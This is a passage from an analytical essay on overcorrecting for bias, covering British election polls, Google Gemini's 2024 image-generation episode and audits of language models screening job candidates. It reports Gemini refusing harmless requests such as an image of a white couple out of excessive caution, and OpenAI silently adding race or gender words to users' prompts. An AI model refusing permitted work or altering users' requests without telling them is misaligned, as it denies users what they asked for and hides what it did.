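Survation's final 2017 poll had the Conservatives ahead by 41% to 40%, slightly too small a lead. The company had changed its methods very little, and its telephone polls used the same approach as its last poll of 2015, which had put the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%, almost exactly right. Survation hadn't published that poll before the 2015 election. Wells recalls that one pollster held back a result in 2015 because it "looked wrong". Survation's success doesn't show that the other companies should have left their 2015 methods alone,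 because a company with an accurate method had less to correct.

YouGov also produced a model that predicted the number of seats by combining a very large sample with information about each constituency. It pointed to a hung parliament, in which no party has a majority, and *The Polls in 2017* (Jennings, 2019) describes it as a successful innovation. But The Independent reports that YouGov's managers didn't believe it and chose to be judged on their conventional poll, which put the Conservatives seven points ahead after an adjustment. Without the adjustment, that poll would have pointed to a hung parliament too. One success is weak evidence for the seat model, though. Projections published by the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft, from a model built on similar principles, predicted a Conservative majority of 60.

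Kantar used turnout weighting and still came fairly close, with a Conservative lead of five points. It estimated each person's chance of voting from their stated intention, their age and whether they had voted in 2015, then made expected turnout one of its weighting targets. ICM weighted its sample to resemble the whole population and adjusted each group for turnout separately. In *The Twilight of the Polls*, Prosser and Mellon (2018) count Kantar's approach as a success and note that ICM's error grew, but say the differences between the two approaches need much more research.

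Both companies had relied on data from 2015, so their use of it can't alone explain why ICM did worse. It's unclear how much turnout weighting helped Kantar. In a poll it completed on 30 May, the weighting raised the Conservative lead from six points to ten. Kantar's final poll may have been more accurate than ICM's because of its sample or because it recorded Labour's late gains.

### What pollsters could know before the vote

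Wells called 2017 an "experimental election" because every company was trying a new method and none would find out whether it worked until the day after the vote. YouGov's latest poll implied that turnout would be 24 points higher among people over 65 than among people under 25. This gap was an estimated 36 points in 2005, 23 in 2010 and 35 in 2015. YouGov's figure was plausible if the gap in 2017 was like that in 2010, but much too small if it was like that in 2015.

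Wells saw two possibilities. Labour's young supporters might really vote, in which case YouGov's figures would be about right and the models based on 2015 would be wrong. Or YouGov's samples might still contain too many politically engaged young people, in which case the Conservatives would win easily. The poll would look the same either way, with many young people supporting Labour and saying they would vote. Prosser and Mellon say more generally that whether weighting has removed the bias in a sample is "essentially unknowable, especially before the fact".

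Adding a turnout model was therefore an understandable precaution in case the first correction had failed. But it would help only if the samples were still too favourable to Labour, and would create an error if they were now about right. The model may have been easier to accept because it gave the result many people expected. Wells, for example, had expected a Conservative majority of around 70.

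In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Sturgis says that the inquiry's recommendation on turnout partly explains the 2017 error. He also says that the inquiry had offered its recommendations as things to consider, not as a guaranteed solution.

### The errors of 2019 and 2024

Several companies undid their turnout changes before the 2019 election. ComRes stopped using its turnout model, and Ipsos MORI stopped matching its data to the turnout pattern of 2015. Some companies also began correcting for faulty memories of past votes. Pollsters often weight a sample so that the share of people who say they voted for each party last time matches the actual result. By 2019, some people who had voted Labour in 2017 no longer said so. A pollster who accepted their answers would think the sample had too few Labour voters and give too much weight to the people who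 still said they had voted Labour.

Stephen Fisher, an Oxford political scientist who had served on the 2015 inquiry, told the Lords that the companies that did best in 2019 had anticipated this problem. YouGov and Opinium interviewed the same panels of people repeatedly, so they could track how the answers changed. They based their correction on measuring the current bias before the election, unlike the turnout models of 2017.

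The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *The Politics of Polling* (2020) gives the average errors for 2015, and the British Polling Council's *The 2024 General Election* gives those for the next three elections. A minus sign means the final polls were too low.

| Election | Conservative share | Labour share | Conservative lead over Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −4.2 | +2.4 | −6.6 |
| 2017 | +0.2 | −5.2 | +5.4 |
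| 2019 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| 2024 | −2.8 | +4.0 | −6.8 |

The polls of 2019 were the most accurate since 2005. In 2024, the polls overstated Labour's winning lead by slightly more than they had misjudged the gap between Labour and the Conservatives in 2015. Both errors favoured Labour, as British polling errors usually have. The 2017 error, which favoured the Conservatives, was an exception.

That doesn't mean pollsters should have kept their 2017 turnout models, since the errors of 2015 and 2024 may have had different causes. A fixed correction in the Conservatives' favour wouldn't have been reliable either. If pollsters had responded to the 2015 error by adding 6.6 points to every later Conservative lead, their 2024 polls would have been almost exactly right, but their 2019 polls would have overstated the Conservative lead by 4.7 points instead of understating it by 1.9.

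## Google's Gemini and the over-diversified images of 2024

In February 2024 Google misjudged when to correct for a bias, whereas British pollsters in 2017 had mainly misjudged how much to correct. Google had adjusted the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to show people of many ethnicities. This suited a request for somebody walking a dog, but Gemini also drew popes and wartime German soldiers as people of many ethnicities. A day after complaints surged, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people.

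### The bias that developers wanted to correct

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. If a request doesn't mention a person's race or sex, the picture will usually show them anyway, and those traits tend to follow patterns in the training data.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated portraits for 146 occupations and used another model to caption them. Among the captions that mentioned gender, only 20% of those for DALL·E 2, an OpenAI model, described a woman. In US labour statistics, women's average share of the same occupations was 47%. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model, came closer to that figure, at 38% and 33%.

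Image generators also showed too few Black people. According to *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), they appeared in 9% of the occupational portraits by Midjourney, 5% of those by Stable Diffusion and 2% of those by DALL·E 2, while 12.6% of American workers were Black. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), a later version of Stable Diffusion drew white people more often than any other group in 21 of 25 professions. Men made up 90% of the images in 16 professions, including doctor and professor.

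Image models were not all biased in the same direction. Stable Diffusion drew Asian people in more than half of the portraits in *Bias in Generative AI*. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), the prompt "person" produced men in 70% of DALL·E 2's images and women in 66% of Stable Diffusion's. Both models drew white people at least 70% of the time. A developer who assumed that their model had the same bias as another could easily misjudge its size or direction.

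### OpenAI's early fixes

OpenAI measured the effect of one of its first bias corrections. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data, and that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. OpenAI then gave the remaining images of women more weight in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering had changed the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by 14% and of "man" by 6%, and reweighting brought both to within about 1% of the original. OpenAI could find the right weights because it still had the unfiltered data to compare against. The method removed only the bias that filtering had added, and left any bias that was already in the original data.

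The next correction had no such baseline. On 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, OpenAI announced a change that applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. The change was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI says that users were then 12 times more likely to describe the images as including people of diverse backgrounds. This is a large effect, but it doesn't show whether the correction was the right size.

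The announcement didn't explain how the change worked, so users tried to find out. They asked for a person holding "a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished. Sometimes the sign showed a word for a race or gender, according to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. OpenAI was apparently adding such words to users' prompts without telling them.

OpenAI was more open about its next model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed ones before sending them to DALL·E 3, and that OpenAI had tuned this rewriting to describe a wider range of people. The rewriting was supposed to happen only when the user had left those details open. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT changed the prompts it should, using a score that is meaningful only for comparing versions. The original version scored 60.8 and the best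 77.1, but OpenAI launched a faster, simpler one that scored 64.0. It also acknowledged that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Developers therefore knew four months before the Gemini episode that this kind of correction could affect prompts that didn't need it.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL·E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of 30 professions, whereas DALL·E 2 had mostly drawn men. The excess of women may have come from the model itself rather than from overcorrection, since OpenAI had found that an early version of DALL·E 3 already tended to draw young white women before the company tuned its prompt rewriting to add variety.

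### February 2024

Google launched image generation in Gemini, the chatbot formerly known as Bard, in early February 2024. The feature used Google's Imagen 2 model.

Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that on 21 February social media users began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Other users had asked for German soldiers in the Second World War and received Black men and Asian women in Nazi uniform. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* describes these images and its journalists' own tests, in which Gemini showed people of colour as Founding Fathers and as popes through the ages. When they asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini produced nothing. Users also found that Gemini would draw a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South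 African couple but not of a white one.

Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base. He said Google would keep doing this for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust its approach for historical ones. On 22 February Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people.

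The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), in which he named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, and that a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should get one.

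The first fault would explain the images of popes and soldiers, and the second would explain why Gemini refused to draw a white couple. Raghavan doesn't discuss that refusal, though, or say why the caution seemed to affect requests for images of white people in particular.

Some press accounts said that Gemini secretly added words about ethnicity to users' prompts. This is plausible, given what OpenAI had done with DALL·E, but Raghavan says only that Google "tuned" the feature. Google could have rewritten prompts, trained the model further on selected pictures, or done both. Prompt rewriting would have been easier to fix, since developers can edit a hidden instruction without retraining the model.

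### Why a weaker correction would not have worked

Suppose an image model draws white people in 85% of its pictures of dog walkers, and its developers want 40%. They add an instruction that lowers the share by 45 percentage points. Without the instruction, the same model draws the signers of the US Declaration of Independence as white every time, which is accurate. If the instruction has the same effect on both requests, the share of white people falls to 40% for dog walkers and 55% for the signers.

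| Instruction | Dog walkers drawn as white (target 40%) | Signers drawn as white (target 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% |
| Half strength | 62.5% | 77.5% |
| Full strength | 40% | 55% |
| Full strength, but not for historical people | 40% | 100% |

Even a weak instruction to diversify makes the pictures of the signers less accurate, and weakening it leaves some of the bias in the pictures of dog walkers. The developers can fix both only by adding a condition on when the instruction applies. The error is one of scope, because a correction that suits the cases it was designed for was applied to a case without the same bias. The grader who took four points from all his friends made a similar error with the friends he had marked fairly.

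OpenAI's 2022 rule, which diversified images of people when the prompt specified neither race nor gender, would not have prevented Gemini's error with popes. The word "pope" specifies neither, so the rule would have applied to popes just as it did to firefighters. Developers need a system that also takes account of who the popes were.

Developers could easily miss the problem in an ordinary test. If 99 of every 100 requests are for people like dog walkers and one is for a signer, the full-strength instruction reduces the average error from 44.6 points to less than half a point. The developers would see a nearly perfect result unless they checked the historical requests separately.

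We can be less sure that Gemini's correction was the right size for ordinary requests, such as pictures of dog walkers. Morris quotes one user who couldn't get a picture of a Caucasian man, and a former Google engineer who complained that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. If Gemini hardly ever drew white people in response to ordinary requests, Google had overcorrected there too. But people share the most striking failures, so we can't tell from these posts how common they were. Generating a few hundred pictures of dog walkers before the pause would have settled the question.

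### Testing the cost to historical accuracy

A few months later, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy other image models lose when asked for diversity. The study could not include Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

Their test, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o, a language model, proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of each group, with and without a diversity instruction, and used software to classify the faces.

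The software had seven categories for race. The main accuracy score is the share of those categories that a picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and Indian people, two categories are wrong and the score is five out of seven. These are the results for DALL·E 3 with one of the two instructions, the one that asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of groups.

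| Prompt | Accuracy | Average surplus of racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The instruction cost about eight percentage points of accuracy, and the other instruction cost about the same. Stable Diffusion lost three to five points. (One set of gender results for DALL·E 3 is identical, digit for digit, to a set for Stable Diffusion, so the race results are safer to rely on.)

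DALL·E 3 showed too many racial groups even without the instruction. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may have added some of them. The software may also have mislabelled some faces, and labelling one white face as Latino or Middle Eastern is enough to add a group. Such mistakes would probably affect every row of the table, so they are unlikely to explain the increase after the instruction.

Wan and colleagues recommend giving the model historical facts. In their test, a language model added facts from Wikipedia passages about the people in question to the prompt, which made the pictures more accurate than they had been without any diversity instruction. This improvement is partly built into the test, because the researchers found the passages with the same kind of search they had used to make the answer key. Step-by-step reasoning without the passages only brought accuracy back to about its level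 without the diversity instruction. Wan and colleagues note that a model could correctly identify everyone at an event as male and still plan to change that because of the instruction.

Diversity instructions can also be too strong when there is a real bias to correct. Wan and colleagues cite Wan and Chang's earlier finding that such instructions could "overshoot" and produce a bias against the usual stereotype. The same instruction can therefore cause an image model to make errors of both size and scope.

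A newer benchmark, from *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025), tests for both too little diversity and too much. It uses 60 short prompts. Twenty, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and gender open, and the other 40, such as "pope" and "samurai", imply a particular race or gender. The researchers generated 100 images for each prompt and calculated two scores. Precision is the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall is the share of the groups fitting the prompt that are shown. For gender, a model that draws both male and female popes has perfect recall but a precision of one half, while a model that draws only male CEOs has perfect precision but a recall of one half.

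Nearly all the models had high precision, meaning they rarely added groups that didn't belong, but many had low recall, meaning they often left out groups that should have appeared. Google's Imagen 3 was among those that showed too little variety. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, as it had the highest recall but was more likely to diversify where it shouldn't.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they steered images towards random races and genders regardless of the prompt, variety increased but precision fell. They got better results by having a language model identify which details a prompt left open and add suitable ones. This method scored highest on both measures, ahead of Firefly and the uncorrected model. The benchmark is small, and another AI model classified the images, but the comparison supports the idea that correcting only the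 details a prompt leaves open can fix problems that making the correction stronger or weaker can't.

Image models can get history wrong even without diversity instructions. For *Synthetic History* (2025), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used three open models to generate 30,000 images of everyday activities in different periods, without asking for diversity. The images included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s, and the mix of races and genders often did not match a language model's estimates of what was plausible for the period. Because those estimates did not come from historical records, the anachronisms are the stronger evidence.

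### Language models that treat groups too much alike

Chatbots make a similar error in text. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Language models that favour job candidates from some groups have a different problem, because a candidate's group shouldn't matter in hiring.

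Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating every group the same. They wrote eight new benchmarks with a total of 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer is to treat two groups alike in half the questions and to distinguish between them in the other half. For example, US law allows a synagogue to limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews.

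They calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind of question that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model distinguished between groups when it should have treated them alike. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind right and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the second kind. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. If a prompt then makes it more reluctant to distinguish between groups, those counts might fall to 400 and 50. Contextual awareness would rise to 0.89, while difference awareness would fall to 0.40.

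The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added prompts that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness got worse in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. When the researchers instead encouraged models to notice differences, difference awareness improved but contextual awareness fell. They conclude that no single prompt is likely to make a model treat groups differently when, and only when, it should.

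Four of the eight benchmarks depend on contested value judgments, such as who may wear a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Someone who disagrees with those judgments could reasonably reject the scores. The other four cover facts such as the law or employment figures, and the prompts usually made those answers worse too, though by less. The models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

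### Gemini's return and current image models

Google announced on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would draw people again, using Imagen 3. Paying subscribers writing in English got the feature back first. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. Google credited technical improvements and better testing, but did not explain how Gemini would now determine when to show a range of people.

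More recent evidence suggests that Google's image models are again producing images with too little diversity. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts with three models and compared the results with US census data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% in images of workers. It also produced too few Black people for every prompt where the census share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 underrepresented white people and produced too many Asian chief executives and actors relative to the census.

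The researchers used another Google model to classify the images. It agreed with human raters fairly well, but it labelled some people as Hispanic whom the raters saw as white. Correcting those labels would increase the excess of white people in Imagen's pictures.

These comparisons all use the US population as the standard. Krawczyk's standard was Google's global user base, which would include far fewer white people, so Imagen 4 Fast would look even more biased by that measure. The results also don't show that Google removed its correction. Mucher and colleagues tested an image model directly, while Raghavan described Gemini as a separate product built on top of one, so their test may not have included corrections made in the app. Their prompts were also all about the present day, so the results can't show whether Gemini now draws popes accurately.

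### Ideology or a missing condition

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which cites the episode without naming Google. It describes a major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about history, and ideologically neutral. Developers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions they give a model, which in Gemini's case would have shown whether it was rewriting prompts.

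The order attributes the pictures to an ideology. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, instead explain that image generators had reproduced stereotypes, and that attempts to stop this sometimes added diversity where it was inappropriate.

The pictures of German soldiers are good evidence for the second reading. It is hard to think of a political programme that pictures of Black and Asian Nazis would serve, but a rule that applied to every picture of a person would produce them. The studies of earlier models also show that Google had a real bias to worry about. But the refusal to draw white couples fits the first reading better. A rule that only added variety wouldn't explain why Gemini blocked that request but allowed one for a Chinese couple, and neither does Raghavan's reference to excessive caution.

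The two readings are partly compatible. Google made a value judgement when it chose its global user base as the standard for open-ended requests, and people can object to that choice even when the pictures contain no historical errors. Failing to exempt popes was a mistake by Google's own standard. Ideology may have made that mistake harder to catch, if employees noticed the pictures before launch and were reluctant to complain. Google hasn't published its pre-launch tests, which would show whether anyone tried a historical prompt.

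## Language models that favour some job candidates after training

Google had good reason to expect an uncorrected image generator to draw too many White people. It is much less clear what bias language models that screen job applicants would have without correction. Many of these models now favour Black candidates over equally qualified White ones, and women over equally qualified men. Some researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models against prejudice.

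Developers had reasons to expect prejudice. When researchers send employers matched applications from invented people, employers tend to respond less often to the Black applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

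To find out whether post-training caused a model to favour some candidates, researchers can compare the model before and after that stage. A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. In post-training, which some papers call alignment, developers then train it to follow instructions and accepted norms.

### Choosing between two invented candidates

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they invented 100 candidates, drawing education, experience and skills from public data about the job. They turned these profiles into realistic CVs with no names or pronouns, and made eight copies of each. A short block of text in each copy stated the candidate's gender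 (male or female), race (Black or White) and whether they reported a disability.

Each model compared 70,800 pairs of different candidates and answered "1" or "2" to show which it would hire. Because every qualification was a number, the researchers could estimate how much each qualification and demographic label contributed to the choice.

They report the labels' effects as log discrimination ratios, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often a model selects one group and how often it selects the other when the candidates are otherwise identical. Zero means equal treatment. The post-trained models averaged +0.119 for women, so they chose women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men (*e*^0.119 ≈ 1.13). If one woman and one man with the same CV applied for 100 jobs, she would get about 53 and he would get about 47.

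The average for Black candidates was +0.079, or 8% more selections than White candidates. For disabled candidates it was −0.066, or 6% fewer. Every post-trained model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but the direction of the effect for disability varied between models.

These effects are small compared with differences in candidates' qualifications. Being a woman was worth about as much as an extra year of education, but less than three extra months of work experience. The effects would matter mainly when two candidates were closely matched.

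### Before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues also compared ten post-trained models, each with its own base model. They found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The percentages are large partly because the base models' effects were tiny.

The table shows the averages for all 29 models, converted to percentages. The first column comes from Wang and colleagues' main benchmark, a 2023 review by Lippens and colleagues of 169 field experiments on human employers.

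| Comparison | Human employers | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Black with White candidates | −32% | +2% | +8% |
| Disabled with non-disabled candidates | −41% | −3% | −6% |

The comparison with humans is rough. In the best-known field experiments, employers inferred race from a name and decided whether to reply to each application, whereas the models read an explicit label and had to pick one of two people. The human figures also vary. A large experiment with Fortune 500 firms by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) implies that employers responded to Black applicants only about 9% less often than to white applicants.

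The comparison between base and post-trained models has a different problem. The base models barely responded to qualifications, and their choices were close to random, which makes every influence look small. Suppose a recruiter would choose the woman 60% of the time using her own judgment, but settles nine decisions in ten by tossing a coin. She will choose the woman only 51% of the time overall. If she stops tossing the coin, the figure rises to 60%, although her preference hasn't changed.

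Wang and colleagues report that post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. One way to allow for this is to divide the effect of each label by the effect of a year's education in the same models. Their published estimates give these values for the matched pairs.

| Label | Worth before post-training | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +14 months of education | +16 months |
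| Black | +10 months | +12 months |
| Disabled | −19 months | −11 months |

By this measure, post-training hardly changed the tilts towards women and Black candidates, and it reduced the penalty for disability. Measured against the other qualifications, those two tilts grew somewhat more, by up to about half, and the disability penalty still shrank. The figures for base models are imprecise, and the 14 months for women, for example, could plausibly be anything from 8 to 20.

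Most of the reported amplification therefore seems to come from post-trained models choosing less randomly, which weakens the case that post-training taught them a new preference. The effect on job applicants is the same either way, because an employer would use a post-trained model, and its choices do depend more on race and gender.

### Whether post-training overshot

Overcorrection requires an earlier bias in the opposite direction. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so on these measurements post-training enlarged an existing tilt rather than overcorrecting.

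Post-training may still have been a theory-driven correction. The people who write and choose training examples know that employers have discriminated against Black applicants, and they may train against that prejudice without measuring whether the base model has it. If it doesn't, they would be correcting for a bias that isn't there, as some readers seem to have done with a speaker who had hardly swayed them.

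This explanation fits the results for race reasonably well. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between human employers and post-trained models is about 1.2 times the human bias against Black applicants, which would be a modest overshoot. The explanation fits the results for gender badly, because employers in the field experiments already slightly favoured women, so correcting for their measured bias would have shifted models towards men. Employers were harshest towards disabled applicants, so a correction proportional to human prejudice should have helped them most, but they were the only group still at a disadvantage after post-training.

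Perhaps the correction depended on how much people write about a prejudice rather than how strong it is. Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully open data. In its safety post-training data, 5.8% of examples mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap is wider among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

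Three groups in one family of models are too few to establish a cause, though. A shortage of supportive examples would also explain a smaller gain for disabled candidates better than it would explain a loss. Researchers could test this explanation by retraining Olmo-3 with more examples about disability.

Post-trained models don't seem to be offsetting women's underrepresentation in particular jobs, either. If they were, they should have favoured women more in jobs that few women do. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a job's share of women and the advantage the models gave women, although the advantage was larger in better-paid jobs.

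Some of the tilt may come from stereotypes. Post-trained models gave more credit for general skills when the candidate was female, Black or disabled. They also counted missing information more heavily against some of these groups. Women had an advantage of about 15% when their CV included work experience and 10% when it didn't, while disabled candidates had a penalty of 7% with work experience and 11% without it. A fixed bonus for each group would not produce this pattern. The pattern is closer to Axt's explanation for the lenient educators, who may have been more impressed by good grades from a student they expected less of.

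A better test would first make the base model choose less randomly. Researchers could train it to compare CVs using examples that never mention race, gender or disability, measure which groups it favours, then add the rest of the post-training and measure again. If the model favoured White candidates before the rest of the post-training and Black candidates after it, that would be good evidence of overcorrection. If it favoured Black candidates both times, as the existing estimates suggest, the result would need another explanation.

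### Audits that found a change of direction

The best evidence for an earlier bias in the opposite direction comes from Gao and colleagues. They gave 14 models pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, output "yes" for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of the 24,024 pairs.

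Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.6 points and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 showed almost no gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, most later models favoured women, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither.

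Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first turned a bias towards White candidates into one towards Black candidates, which would be an overcorrection, and that better methods then brought models closer to neutral. If GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were the same model before and after a correction, a bias of 2.1 points would have been corrected by 2.7 points.

But they are different models, and GPT-3.5-turbo had already gone through post-training, so its result doesn't measure the bias of an uncorrected model. It is also the only 2023 model in the audit. The story would be much more convincing if one or two other models from that year had the same bias.

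Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched automatically for biases in language models' decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested features of an application that might sway a decision, then wrote versions with and without each feature. The researchers checked whether the change altered the tested model's decision, and whether the model's written reasoning cited the feature as a reason.

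Across six models, all 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Eleven of the gender effects and nine of the race or ethnicity effects were in hiring, where the difference was typically 3 to 5 percentage points. These counts overstate how much independent evidence there is. For instance, four of the gender effects in hiring come from changing the candidate's gender in four ways for one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The counts also exclude openly discussed influences, because the search discarded any feature cited in more than 30% of the model decisions it changed.

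Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that overcorrection in safety training may explain the favouritism, but say they have no direct evidence for this. They propose comparing base models with their post-trained versions, or varying the occupation, since their own hiring test used only a software engineering job. Wang and colleagues did both. Their results support the idea that post-training increases the favouritism in practice, but not that it reversed an earlier prejudice.

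A seventh model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, discussed demographics unusually openly in its written reasoning. In university admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background as a strength that "adds diversity value", but in loan decisions it treated such information as irrelevant. If that reasoning is accurate, Grok favoured diversity as a qualification in admissions rather than correcting for suspected bias. However, a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it made a decision. Most of the other models changed their decisions without citing race or gender.

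### Black men and smaller models

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by An, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, which used more than 360,000 randomised CVs. By this account, the audit found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Black women but gave Black men lower scores. If post-training had simply taught these models to favour Black people, Black men should have benefited too.

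Wang and colleagues instead found that the advantages for women and for Black candidates roughly added together. Post-trained models in their experiment chose Black men about 10% more often than otherwise identical White men. The two studies tested different models, and the effects in the 2025 audit were only one or two percentage points. An explicit label such as "Black or African American" might also trigger a model's training about discrimination more strongly than other signs of race do. Gao and colleagues found a tilt towards Black candidates when only names indicated race, but their results for race combine men and women, which could hide a disadvantage for Black men.

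Some post-trained models favour other groups. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models on simple invented profiles. Google's Gemma 2B Instruct favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. In university admissions, the gap between White and Black applicants was 15 percentage points. Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct favoured Asian and Latino applicants over Black and White ones. Nguyen and Tan did not test the corresponding base models, so Gemma's bias could remain from a correction that was too small, or it could be one that post-training did not affect.

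### How the wording of a job advert changes the result

Kitahara and Yamaguchi changed the job adverts while keeping the candidates the same. They asked six small models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to each candidate. The prompts gave the candidate's race but no qualifications. They wrote 20 pairs of adverts with matching job titles. One advert in each pair used inclusive wording, such as a welcome to people from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can suggest that outsiders are not wanted.

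| Person's race | Inclusive advert | Exclusionary advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the gap in the first column "prosocial overcorrection". They describe the second column as a penalty for non-White people, because their scores fell further than White people's. The exclusionary wording removed most of the other groups' advantage, but White people still had the lowest average score.

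Some individual models showed larger differences. Gemma 3 rated non-White people up to 2.03 points higher than White people for the inclusive adverts, while Mistral rated them 1.27 points lower for the exclusionary ones. These results show that an audit using only one style of advert could misrepresent a model. They don't show that the two models react in opposite ways to the same text, because the figures come from different adverts.

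The wording of the adverts also affected how women scored relative to men. Women scored higher than men for adverts that emphasised cooperation (7.53 against 7.11) and slightly lower for adverts that emphasised competition (6.72 against 6.85).

The high scores for non-White people aren't necessarily mistakes. The models rated how strongly to recommend the job to the person, and a job that welcomes underrepresented applicants may suit a Black applicant particularly well. The result would be stronger evidence of bias if the models had been judging whether a candidate was good enough for the job.

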